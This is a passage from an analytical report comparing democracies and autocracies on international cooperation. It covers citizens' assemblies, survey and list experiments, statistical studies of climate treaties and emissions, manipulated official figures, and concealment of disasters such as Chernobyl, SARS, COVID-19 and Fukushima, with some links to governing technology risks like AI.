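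The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens' assemblies ask everyone else to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. Expert boards face a similar complaint, but their members can at least claim special knowledge. Some experimental evidence is consistent with Lafont's objection. When a single leader chose the rule for a group, cooperation rose by more than the rule itself could explain if the group had elected the leader, but not if the leader had been picked by lottery.

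Small sample size is another difficulty. A perfectly random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a second sample could easily reverse a 55 to 45 vote. A large majority would be much more informative.

### Assemblies across borders

The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis had 100 members. Its organisers drew 100 places on the map by lot, with densely populated places more likely to be drawn. Local organisations recruited several candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose members to match the world's population by sex, age, education and other characteristics. The members came from 49 countries, so about three quarters of the world's states had no member. They received a briefing written with the help of scientists and other experts, and deliberated online for 68 hours over eleven weeks with help from interpreters and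 local hosts.

Their declaration, which they first presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, called for strict enforcement of the Paris Agreement and for laws against ecocide, the severe destruction of nature. It shows that people from very different countries, including China, can agree on a demanding text. It is harder to tell from the declaration how much the process changed their minds, since everyone had read the same briefing and nobody had to pay for the proposals. The assembly had no formal role in the negotiations, and no government had promised to adopt its conclusions. Its organisers have since campaigned for a permanent global citizens' assembly.

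The European Union has gone further, and its institutions can act on what citizens propose. For the Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022, it selected 800 people at random, a third of them aged 16 to 25, and divided them into four panels. The panels heard from experts and sent recommendations to a plenary of politicians and some of the citizens. The conference's 49 final proposals included ending the national veto in most areas of EU policy. The European Parliament asked for a convention to change the treaties, but thirteen elected member governments warned against a premature attempt, and the veto remained.

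National assemblies have sometimes had much more influence. Ireland's parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens to consider the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. The assembly recommended ending the ban, and in a 2018 referendum 66 per cent of voters agreed. The referendum also partly answers Lafont's objection, because citizens outside the assembly could accept or reject its advice. There is no equivalent global referendum, and a global assembly's proposals still need the consent of each government.

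Companies have run the largest exercises on AI. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing materials, discussed chatbots in small online groups and put questions to experts. The organisers surveyed them before and afterwards, and also surveyed a control group that did not deliberate. This measures changes of opinion better than comparing an assembly with its own final statement. Majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that draw on a user's past conversations or behave like humans, as long as users know about it.

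Meta could use these results in designing its products but had no obligation to follow them. The company also chose the topic, and whether a chatbot should seem human is a very different question from whether states should let foreign inspectors into their data centres. All four countries hold free elections, so the forum provides little evidence about deliberation under authoritarian rule, where participants may have reason to be careful about what they say.

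### What people say they would accept

Surveys reach many more people than assemblies but give them less time to think. To find out what makes people accept an international body's authority, researchers describe organisations to respondents, vary the features at random and compare the ratings. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg did this in four countries in different parts of the world, with organisations that dealt with economics, security and climate change. They reported in 2019 that both procedure and performance mattered. People had more confidence in a body that made decisions openly and fairly, and in one that solved problems and shared the benefits fairly.

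A body can therefore lose support by deciding in secret or by achieving nothing, even if it does well on the other count. This complicates the dispute over whether expert bodies can be accountable, since the public seems to want what both sides emphasise. But people who accept an organisation in a survey may not comply with it when it closes a local factory.

Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate treaties. Support fell as the cost to households rose, and it grew when more countries took part and when an independent body checked compliance. Respondents behaved much like the conditional cooperators in laboratory experiments, who are willing to pay if others do.

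It isn't clear that people under authoritarian rule want very different global institutions from people in democracies. Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera surveyed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States about possible designs for the United Nations. On the whole, respondents favoured designs that maintained or increased the UN's authority over its members and gave citizens a say in its decisions. In a later survey of seventeen countries, Ghassim and Markus Pauli found majority support for a democratic world government limited to global issues in every country except the United States. The American result suggests that citizens of democracies aren't always keener on global institutions.

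Polls on AI show wide support for international rules in principle. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries, roughly three quarters wanted international law to regulate AI. Agreeing on who should make the rules is harder. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China, the two countries whose participation matters most.

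Neither poll asked people to weigh an agreement against its likely drawbacks, such as slower medical research or the risk that a rival cheats. People who support "international regulation" may also have in mind anything from a voluntary code to a ban, so a government can learn little from their support about which treaty its citizens would accept.

Answers from autocracies need further caution because people may be afraid to criticise official policy. A list experiment can protect them. Half the respondents see, say, three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, yet no individual has revealed an opinion on it.

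Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in China and published the results in 2024. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. Support estimated from the list experiments was between 50 and 70 per cent, which may still be too high if some respondents did not trust the method.

AI rules are a less dangerous subject than the party, so the distortion is probably smaller, but it could grow if the government took a firm position on, for example, foreign inspections. List experiments also cannot correct for news censorship, because someone who was never able to read about a laboratory accident may sincerely believe the laboratory is safe.

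## Cross-country statistics on treaties, compliance and emissions

Political scientists compare many countries to study what governments do, not just what people say in surveys. They score each country on democracy and on cooperation, measured for example by how soon it joined a treaty or how fast its emissions grew, and check whether the two scores are correlated.

Democracies also differ from autocracies in other ways, so researchers add controls, usually for wealth and trade and sometimes for power. The simplest version fits an equation to the data:

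cooperation = a + b × democracy + c × income + d × trade + …

Here b is the estimated difference in cooperation between two countries that are one point apart in democracy but alike in income and trade. Researchers include income so that they don't attribute its effect to democracy, but they can only control for differences they have measured. They call b statistically significant if an estimate that large would rarely arise by chance (usually less than one time in twenty), though a significant effect can still be very small.

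### Who joins treaties

Studies find fairly consistently that democracies are more likely to join environmental agreements. *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum 2019) reports that a 2002 study by Eric Neumayer compared the commitment of 159 countries to four environmental agreements and found strong evidence that democracies committed themselves more. *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Bättig and Bernauer 2009) reports that a later study by Jana von Stein, covering 140 countries from 1992 to 2005, found that democracy tended to increase formal participation in climate agreements.

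One explanation is that some rulers need many more supporters than others. Suppose a ruler has 10 billion dollars to spend. If 1,000 officers and officials keep the ruler in power, each can get 10 million dollars. If the ruler depends on 10 million voters, each can get only 1,000 dollars, and the ruler may win more support by spending the money on clean air or flood defences. Bättig and Bernauer add that members of a small elite can move away from polluted areas, and that free research and a free press make the public more aware of dangers it can't see.

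This argument works best for national public goods. Most of the benefit of a country's emissions cuts goes abroad, so its voters have little more reason to want them than its generals do. Bättig and Bernauer reply that free riding also weakens the incentive to cut emissions in autocracies. That is fair, but if the incentive is weak in both democracies and autocracies, the difference between them may also be small.

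Membership is also a poor measure once nearly every country has joined, so studies of the UN climate convention mostly compare how quickly governments ratified. Early ratification helps a treaty enter into force, but a country that ratifies two years later may do more to carry it out than one that ratified early.

### Cooperation between pairs of states

In a 1999 study, Brett Ashley Leeds measured cooperation more broadly, using records of events between pairs of states from 1953 to 1978. She argued that leaders make more credible promises when they are accountable at home and cannot easily change policy. Pairs of democracies cooperated most, as she expected, and pairs of one democracy and one autocracy cooperated less than pairs of autocracies.

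This second result is discouraging for coordination on technology risks, because an agreement between the United States and either China or Russia would be between a democracy and an autocracy. However, Leeds's data come from the Cold War, when many such mixed pairs were on opposing sides, so it is hard to separate the effect of regime type from that of the rivalry.

In a 2014 study, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez compared different types of autocracy using events from 1990 to 2004. They expected single-party regimes to cooperate more than military or personalist ones, because their leaders are more accountable, their policies are harder to reverse and their decisions are more transparent. The results supported this, and fit well with Weeks's finding that targets take threats from single-party regimes about as seriously as threats from democracies. But both studies of cooperation rely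 on reported events, which can include friendly summits that are much easier to arrange than inspections.

Autocrats sometimes have more to gain from a binding agreement than elected leaders do. Eric Arias, James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff reported in 2018 that bilateral investment treaties helped autocrats stay in office more than they helped elected leaders. In these treaties, two states promise to protect each other's investors and usually let them take disputes to international arbitration. Lenders charge more when an autocrat could seize a factory or refuse to repay a loan. A treaty makes the autocrat's promises more credible, which lowers borrowing costs and leaves more money for keeping supporters loyal. An elected leader gains less if courts already hold the government to its promises.

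Weak domestic constraints can therefore make a ruler more eager to accept international ones. But an investment treaty benefits the ruler directly, and investors who win in arbitration can try to collect from the state's property abroad. A treaty limiting virus research would not provide that direct benefit or a similar way to collect damages.

In 2015 Mattes, Leeds and Royce Carroll found that a country's votes in the UN General Assembly shifted more when a new leader drew support from different social groups than the previous one, but mainly in countries that weren't democracies. This is some evidence against the view that changes of leader make democracies especially unreliable, although American policy on the Paris Agreement is a large exception.

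Other researchers look at which governments co-sponsor General Assembly resolutions. Co-sponsorship is a slightly stronger sign of cooperation than a vote because a government has to volunteer. But most of these resolutions are only recommendations, and two governments that sponsor the same text may simply want the same thing. Researchers therefore cannot tell from either votes or sponsorship whether a government would give something up for the sake of others.

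### Climate promises and emissions

Emissions do have a cost, and Bättig and Bernauer compared them with promises for 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. Their index of policy output runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to four things:

- whether a country ratified the UN climate convention, and how soon
- whether it ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and how soon
- whether it submitted its latest national climate report, and whether the report was on time
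- how often it paid its contribution to the convention's secretariat on time.

The table sets some countries' scores beside the average yearly change in their greenhouse gas emissions per person.

| Country | Policy output, 0 to 1 | Yearly change in emissions per person, 1990–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | −0.6% |
| Germany | 0.85 | −1.3% |
| Norway | 0.83 | +1.8% |
| China | 0.65 | +4.4% |
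| United States | 0.63 | +0.1% |
| India | 0.60 | +2.9% |
| North Korea | 0.52 | −4.6% |
| Iran | 0.45 | +3.9% |

Norway promised a great deal while its emissions rose. North Korea had the largest fall because its economy collapsed in the 1990s.

With controls for income, trade, economic growth, exposure to climate change and emissions in 1990, each extra point on a seven-point democracy scale added about 0.03 to a country's policy output. Going from China's level of democracy, the lowest, to Canada's, the highest, added 0.19, almost half the difference in policy output between Iran and Germany.

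The results for emissions were much less clear. The same move from China's level of democracy to Canada's improved a country's score for emissions per person by only 0.06 on another scale from 0 to 1. Democracy had no significant effect on how fast emissions grew, which Bättig and Bernauer consider the better test because a country's level of emissions partly reflects decisions made long before climate change was a concern. More democratic countries did significantly worse on a third measure, which compares emissions with the historical path of 13 European countries at similar incomes.

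Transport may explain part of the difference between countries' promises and their emissions. More democratic countries had faster growth in transport emissions, though the estimate was weakly significant, while democracy made no clear difference to emissions from electricity and heat. A government can regulate a few hundred power stations without most voters noticing, but they would notice restrictions on driving.

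Bättig and Bernauer also subtracted each country's policy output from its performance on emissions, and found that rich and democratic countries fell furthest short of their promises. Politicians may overpromise because voters are too busy or too poorly informed to check whether they deliver. If so, the audience costs that should make democracies reliable were weak in this case.

But the index of promises mostly records formalities. A government could score perfectly by ratifying two treaties quickly, submitting its reports and paying its dues. China's ratification of Kyoto counted as much as Germany's, even though the protocol capped Germany's emissions but not China's. The study therefore shows that formal commitment predicts emissions poorly, but it can't show whether democracies kept their Kyoto promises, because its emissions data stop in 2004, before the protocol entered into force.

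### Corruption, elections and civil liberties

A climate law achieves little if polluters can bribe the inspectors. In *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change*, Povitkina (2018) tested whether corruption explains why some democracies do better than others on climate change. She studied 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and scored each from 0 to 10 on democracy and on absence of corruption.

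In her comparison between countries, an extra point of democracy changes the natural logarithm of carbon dioxide emissions per person by

0.101 − 0.028 × (absence of corruption).

The estimated effect of democracy on emissions is −0.179, or about 16 per cent lower emissions, for a country with a corruption score of 10, the cleanest possible. The reduction is 6 or 7 per cent at a score of 6, roughly Slovakia's level, and close to zero at a score of 3. It was statistically significant only in countries that scored above 6, about 35 per cent of the sample. Low corruption made no clear difference without democracy either, so Saudi Arabia had no clear advantage over the more corrupt Yemen.

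Povitkina illustrates this with Brazil and Germany. Brazil adopted laws to protect its forests, but local officials took bribes to allow clearing. Germany enforced its emission standards and cut carbon dioxide emissions by 27 per cent between 1990 and 2015, but part of that cut came from the collapse of East German industry after reunification, which had little to do with honest enforcement.

In her data, 78 per cent of the variation is between countries rather than within them over time. The main result therefore depends on comparing countries like Austria and Slovakia, which differ in many other ways. Within countries, a one-point increase in the democracy score was associated with emissions only 2 or 3 per cent lower.

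A single democracy score can also hide opposing effects. Von Stein (2020), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between*, divided democracy into fair elections, civil liberties and constraints on the executive. Elections should make governments do what citizens want, which may be cheap petrol. Civil liberties let both environmental groups and industry organise. Constraints should slow all policy changes, good or bad.

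Across 157 countries, fairer elections were associated with higher greenhouse gas emissions (a coefficient of +0.090) and stronger civil liberties with lower emissions (−0.115). Constraints had no clear effect. The first two nearly cancel out, which may be one reason studies that use a single score disagree. The association between civil liberties and lower emissions was weaker where manufacturing made up more of the economy, as one would expect if factory owners and workers use their freedom to oppose regulation. Fairer elections were also associated with more protected land, perhaps because national parks are more visible to voters than avoided emissions.

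These estimates are less reliable than they look, because few countries have one part of democracy without the others. The correlations between the three parts range from 0.71 to 0.79, where 1 would mean they always move together. The results therefore depend heavily on the few countries where the parts diverge. Von Stein mentions Fiji, where the government postponed elections for almost a decade after a 2006 coup and suppressed the press, but much of civil society carried on as before.

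Most of these studies also assume that an institution has the same effect under every kind of regime. *The Effects of Democratic and Nondemocratic Institutions on CO2 Emissions* (Escher and Walter-Rogg, 2023) avoids this assumption by analysing 66 democracies and 69 autocracies separately, from 1990 to 2020. In democracies, more participation by civil society was associated with a better long-term trend in emissions but with larger year-to-year increases. In autocracies, stronger local and regional democracy was associated with a better long-term trend.

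Autocracies whose leaders depended more on a ruling party had faster annual growth in emissions. Single-party regimes may be more cooperative than other autocracies, as Mattes and Rodríguez found, but this doesn't seem to have slowed the growth of their emissions. Some of them, such as China and Vietnam, industrialised very quickly in these years. The long-term results are especially tentative because the model for democracies estimates the effects of 20 variables from only 66 countries.

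### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement calls for a target from every country, so researchers can compare what governments promise as well as whether they sign. Tørstad and colleagues compared pledges using a measure that estimates how much the world would warm by 2100 if every country were as ambitious as the one being assessed. The measure applies whichever principle for sharing the effort is most favorable to that country. The results ranged from 1.2°C for the most ambitious pledges to more than 5.1°C for the least ambitious, which included those of China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

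With controls for income, vulnerability to climate change and revenue from fossil fuels, a country with a 1 per cent higher democracy score had a pledge about 0.29 per cent more ambitious. Without the controls, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.12) and not significant. Democracies tend to be rich, and the measure of ambition sets a higher standard for rich countries. So democracies promised more than autocracies of similar wealth, but as a group they were no closer than autocracies to meeting the standard set for them. The adjusted figure is more useful for predicting what a change of regime would do, but it doesn't show whether today's democracies promise enough.

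Countries updated their pledges a few years later, and *The Power of Peers* (Van Coppenolle, 2025) analysed both rounds with the same measure. Countries that scored half a point higher on a democracy scale from 0 to 1 made pledges that were, on average, about 1°C more ambitious in the first round and 1.4°C more ambitious in the second. Among countries with the same first pledge, a score half a point higher was still associated with 0.9°C more ambition in the second round, so more democratic countries raised their targets further.

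Van Coppenolle also tested whether governments follow their peers. Pledges converged among countries in the same region, among countries with similar levels of democracy and, less clearly, among countries that vote alike at the UN. Belonging to the same international organisations or climate negotiating groups made no difference. Only the regional result was consistent across further tests. Countries may also converge because they face similar conditions, without influencing one another.

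These are strong results about policy output, but governments bear no burden from a pledge until they have to carry it out. The pledge that the United States made under Joe Biden counts as ambition in such data, even though his successor has since withdrawn the country from the agreement.

### Whether democracy is the cause

Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, found no significant effect of backsliding on the number of climate policies or on emissions in 160 countries between 1991 and 2022. If democracy itself keeps emissions down, emissions should rise when a country becomes less democratic. The study compared countries whose democracy score fell by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 with estimates of what would have happened otherwise. The result was the same when the analysis included only right-wing governments.

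In one of the main models, the estimates are compatible with a range from about 6 per cent fewer climate policies to 12 per cent more, so backsliding probably had no large immediate effect. But the data count only the policies that governments adopt, and a hostile government would be expected to weaken or repeal existing ones. Emissions may also respond slowly because power stations last for decades.

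Researchers disagree about what the literature shows overall. Bernauer and Böhmelt call the evidence "quite robust" that democracies have better climate policies than autocracies of similar wealth, although they add that virtually no liberal democracy is doing enough to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Escher and Walter-Rogg call the findings on climate outcomes ambiguous, and cite a 2022 study by Selseng and colleagues that found that none of five kinds of democracy had an effect over time. Both views are defensible if the first is mainly about policies and pledges and the second is mainly about emissions.

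Compliance figures are also hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose a treaty requires a 10 per cent cut in some pollutant. The only democracies that join are sixty that were already planning the cut. Forty autocracies also join, twenty that were already planning the cut and twenty that want the aid that comes with membership. All the democracies then comply, but only half the autocracies do. The treaty has changed nobody's emissions, and the difference in compliance doesn't show which regimes would keep a promise when doing so is difficult.

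Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that formally accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for imports and other current transactions mostly kept to it, especially if they had a strong rule of law at home. Von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments already differed from the rest, and that the commitment itself had much less effect than it seemed. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar beforehand and still found some effect. Treaties may therefore attract states that would behave well anyway and also hold some of them to their commitments later.

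In other work on human rights treaties, von Stein argued that democracies keep their promises more often "in large part because they only make promises they know they can keep" (quoted by Bättig and Bernauer). If she is right, democracies that sign a treaty can be relied on to comply, but few may sign a demanding one. Autocracies, by contrast, can join treaties they are unlikely to keep. James Vreeland found in 2008 that dictatorships with several political parties practised more torture than other dictatorships, yet were more likely to join the UN Convention against Torture.

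Kyoto's first period, from 2008 to 2012, has an excellent compliance record for the same reason. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen reported in 2016 that all 36 countries that fully took part had complied, although nine emitted more than their allowance and had to use credits from elsewhere. The 36 did not include the United States, which never ratified, or Canada, which withdrew. Both democracies would probably have missed their targets. Several former communist countries met their targets easily because their heavy industry had collapsed in the 1990s.

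The effect of democracy is also hard to separate from the effect of wealth. In Bättig and Bernauer's data, the correlation between income and democracy is 0.59. Their results did not change when they left out the richest tenth of countries, but there are few rich autocracies, and most of them export oil or gas. At high incomes, the studies mostly compare countries like Denmark with countries like Qatar, and oil could explain much of the difference. Most of these studies also count only emissions within a country's borders, so they miss those that rich countries cause by importing goods. Some governments also falsify the official figures that researchers use.

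The Paris studies also contain fewer independent cases than countries. More than twenty of the countries belong to the European Union, which submits one joint pledge, so treating them as separate decisions makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

These statistics count each country equally, which is their biggest limitation for transnational technology risks. Tuvalu affects the estimates as much as China does, but only nine states have nuclear weapons and even fewer can build the most advanced AI. An average over 170 countries is a poor guide to such a small group. Bättig and Bernauer's equation explains only about a third of the variation in policy output. It predicts that a full democracy will score 0.19 higher than a country like China, but the United States scored 0.02 lower than China, mainly because it never ratified Kyoto.

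### Organisations of autocracies

Autocracies can cooperate closely when their rulers benefit. *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, a 2023 article by Christina Cottiero and Stephan Haggard, examines how international organisations made up largely of autocracies help their members' governments stay in power. Such organisations can provide loans, send election observers who approve a flawed vote, help members pursue dissidents abroad and, in an emergency, send troops.

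Maria Debre tested a similar idea with data on regional organisations from 1946 to 2010. Autocratic regimes lasted longer if they belonged to organisations with more autocratic members. Membership protected them against popular unrest and demands for democracy but not against military coups. Debre suggests this is because protests are more likely than coups to spread to neighbouring countries, which gives other members a reason to help.

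Such help can arrive quickly. In March 2011 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to Bahrain under the Gulf Cooperation Council while its government was suppressing mass protests. In January 2022 the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance, sent more than 2,000 troops to Kazakhstan within days of a request from its president. These governments kept a demanding promise to one another, so states without elections can cooperate.

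But they had a much stronger motive than most shared risks provide, since each ruler might need the same help one day. In 1993, five Central Asian states, most of them autocracies since independence, set up a joint fund to save the Aral Sea, but they kept diverting its rivers to grow cotton and other crops, and most of the southern part has dried up. Kazakhstan partly restored the smaller northern part with a dam on its own territory, which the World Bank helped fund. One case can't show that democracies would have done better, but the contrast between the two examples suggests that autocracies are most likely to cooperate on a technology risk if it threatens their rulers' hold on power. An engineered pathogen in the hands of rebels would threaten it, but pollution that mainly harms farmers and foreigners probably would not.

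## Evidence on concealment of accidents, outbreaks and official data

A government can respond to a danger that starts abroad only once it knows about it, and delays can increase the harm. If infections double every five days, an outbreak is about 18 times larger after three weeks. If autocracies hide accidents and outbreaks more often than democracies do, that would be a serious drawback in a partner, however many treaties they join. Counting known cover-ups can't show whether they do, because a free press exposes more of them. Some researchers have instead looked for official figures that outsiders can check.

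### Economic growth seen from space

Satellites record how brightly each country shines at night, and light tends to increase with economic activity. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared these measurements with official figures for economic output in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. In simplified form, the method fits

reported growth = a + (b + c × autocracy) × growth in light.

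If c is positive, the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez found that c is positive, and estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. Over 21 years at these rates, an economy that had grown by 52 per cent would appear to have grown by 75 per cent.

The gap remained after Martinez accounted for economic structure and level of development, which might affect how light follows growth. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer checks. Satellite data cannot show that anyone lied, but this pattern is hard to explain without manipulation.

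Elected governments also exaggerate growth. Chan and co-authors studied democracies using the same kind of data and found that overstating growth by about 1 per cent preceded a rise of about 0.5 per cent in the share of voters intending to support the incumbent.

### Reported and actual deaths from COVID-19

A year into the COVID-19 pandemic, democracies had on average reported 3.7 times as many deaths per person as autocracies. To check such figures, researchers use excess deaths, the number of people who died minus the number who would normally have died in the same period. If 10,000 people usually die in a country each month and 13,000 die in one month of the pandemic, there are 3,000 excess deaths. If the government reports only 1,000 COVID-19 deaths for that month, 2,000 excess deaths remain unexplained.

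In *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, Knutsen and Kolvani (2022) compared official COVID-19 death tolls with *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths for up to 175 countries. Democracies had higher official death tolls than autocracies, mostly because autocracies underreported deaths. There was no clear overall link between democracy and actual deaths, but among states with capable administrations, democracies had fewer deaths than autocracies and reported them more accurately.

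A gap between reported Covid-19 deaths and excess deaths can arise without dishonesty. Some people died of other illnesses because hospitals were full, while influenza almost disappeared, which lowered total deaths. In *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, Neumayer and Plümper (2022) adjusted for such differences, using measures such as infection rates, vaccination and national income, and still found a larger gap in autocracies. They also describe how a government can lower its count without inventing numbers, for example by counting only people who tested positive before they died. Turkey stopped publishing its total number of deaths, which made the comparison harder.

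Many governments don't know how many of their people have died. India had reported about 480,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 4.7 million excess deaths. Poor registration of deaths explains part of that difference, but the Indian government also disputed the estimate. Knutsen and Kolvani argue that an honest count requires the ability to register deaths and the willingness to publish the numbers.

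Together, the studies of growth and deaths are good evidence that autocracies publish less accurate figures on average. They provide less evidence about early warnings, which matter more to neighbouring countries than the final count.

### Chernobyl

The designers of the reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, knew from tests at another plant in 1983 that the control rods, which should slow the nuclear reaction, could briefly speed it up. They promised changes but did not make them, and the operators' instructions did not explain the danger.

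- **26 April 1986:** Reactor 4 exploded at 1:23 a.m. The plant's managers informed Moscow within hours but reported radiation far below the true level. A government commission arrived that evening.
- **27 April:** The authorities evacuated nearly 50,000 people from Pripyat, the town beside the plant. They still told no other country.
- **28 April:** In the morning, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes found no leak of their own, and the wind pointed to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they had no information. At 9 p.m. Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences.
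- **1 May:** The May Day parade in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres from the reactor, went ahead.

Local managers misled Moscow about the radiation at Chernobyl, but the Soviet leadership knew enough to evacuate a town a day before it told anyone abroad. The central government was therefore responsible for the failure to warn other countries.

Exposure of the Chernobyl accident quickly changed Soviet behaviour. In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and unusually frank account of it, although they blamed the operators much more than the design. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union signed it the same day. The convention requires states to notify other countries immediately, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if a release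 of radiation could affect them. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to report.

Radiation is easy to detect from abroad, which makes this promise easier to check than most. Air samples also later exposed hidden production of the ozone-destroying gas CFC-11. But an anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 left no such evidence abroad, and an accident with an AI system might not either. A US–China channel for AI incidents would therefore depend on each side's willingness to use it.

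### SARS and the International Health Regulations

China's government had much more time to warn others about severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a coronavirus, because the virus spread unnoticed abroad for months.

- **November 2002:** The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong province.
- **Late January 2003:** Medical experts sent the provincial health bureau a report on the new disease. It was marked top secret, and for three days nobody with permission to open it was available.
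- **10–11 February:** WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange disease in Guangdong. The next day, officials acknowledged 305 cases and five deaths but said the outbreak was under control.
- **21 February:** An infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests carried the virus to Canada, Singapore and Vietnam.
- **3 April:** China's health minister said that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew of about 60 in one hospital and wrote to television stations. *Time* magazine published his account.
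- **20 April:** The government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count from 37 to 339.

SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. WHO's members responded in 2005 by rewriting the International Health Regulations, which had required reports of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. A state must now assess any unusual health event within 48 hours and, if it may be an international emergency, notify WHO within the next 24. WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to respond to them within a day, which reduces the government's control over the first warning. WHO still cannot send inspectors without the state's consent or punish a state that hides an outbreak.

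### The first weeks of COVID-19

The new rules faced their hardest test in the Chinese city of Wuhan.

- **30–31 December 2019:** Wuhan's health authority sent hospitals an urgent notice about unexplained pneumonia, which leaked online within hours. The next day it published a statement reporting 27 cases, and WHO's office in China found the statement on its website.
- **1–3 January 2020:** WHO asked China for information and received it two days later, after the 24-hour deadline. Police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for having warned colleagues.
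- **11 January:** The virologist Zhang Yongzhen's team released the virus's genome without official permission, about six days after sequencing it. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day.
- **14 January:** China's top health official told provincial colleagues in a private teleconference that the virus might be spreading between people. On the same day, WHO publicly repeated China's preliminary finding that there was no clear evidence of this.
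- **20 January:** The government's leading expert confirmed on television that the virus did spread between people. Wuhan went into lockdown three days later, after about five million people had left the city.

WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak within days of local doctors raising the alarm, whereas it learned of SARS almost three months after the first known case. This was partly due to the internet and better laboratories, but the revised International Health Regulations also allowed WHO to ask questions immediately, though they did much less to ensure complete answers. Lai and colleagues estimated in 2020 that acting one week earlier could have reduced the number of cases in China by 66 per cent, and three weeks earlier by 95 per cent.

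### Concealment in democracies

British government scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. For months, officials restricted what the scientists could say about it, partly to protect beef exports, and the first scientific description appeared in October 1987. In July 1988, Britain's elected government banned farmers from giving cattle and sheep the feed that spread the disease, but it allowed exports of the feed to continue, and exports to the rest of the European Community rose sharply in 1989.

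Until March 1996, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe. That month they announced that ten people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from the cattle disease BSE. It has killed 178 people in Britain. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk to humans was remote. But the inquiry also found that the government had been so anxious to avoid alarm that people felt betrayed when the danger proved real.

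In Japan, an inspector told the nuclear regulator in 2000 that the electricity company TEPCO had falsified safety records. The regulator gave the inspector's name to TEPCO and took two years to make the matter public. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was prepared for less than six. TEPCO gave the regulator this estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height caused three reactors to melt down. Japan promptly informed the International Atomic Energy Agency of the emergency, but TEPCO's president told staff not to use the word "meltdown", and the company avoided it for two months.

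| What others did not know | When officials or managers knew | When it became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chernobyl explosion | 26 April 1986 | 28 April 1986 | Swedish radiation alarms |
| The size of Beijing's SARS outbreak | Early April 2003 | 20 April 2003 | A surgeon's letter to the media |
| That COVID-19 might spread between people | 14 January 2020 at the latest | 20 January 2020 | An official expert on television |
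| BSE in British cattle | November 1986 | October 1987 | An article in a veterinary journal |
| TEPCO's tsunami estimate | 2008 | August 2011 | Disclosure after the disaster |

Concealment lasted longest in the two democracies. The comparison is unfair to them because an exploding reactor or a fast epidemic is soon noticed, whereas BSE incubates for years and a tsunami may never come. Still, these cases show that a slow or hypothetical danger can stay hidden for a long time despite elections and a free press.

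The countries differed more clearly in what they disclosed afterwards. Britain's inquiry published its evidence and criticised ministers and officials by name. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission that called Fukushima a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. China let a WHO-led team into Wuhan in 2021 but refused to give it the raw data on early patients. Public inquiries come too late to help the first victims, but they let other countries learn from the mistake.

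### Why officials hide bad news

In an autocracy, an official's career depends on superiors, who may blame whoever reports a problem. After SARS, China built an online system through which hospitals could alert Beijing directly, but in Wuhan local officials made hospitals clear cases with them first. The city's mayor later said he had needed authorisation from higher authorities to disclose the outbreak.

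If news of an outbreak had to pass through four levels of officials, and each passed it on 80 per cent of the time, it would reach the top only 41 per cent of the time. If a newspaper also had an even chance of discovering the outbreak independently, the figure would rise to about 70 per cent. An autocrat who censors the press therefore loses a source of information, and may be unable to warn other countries even when willing to.

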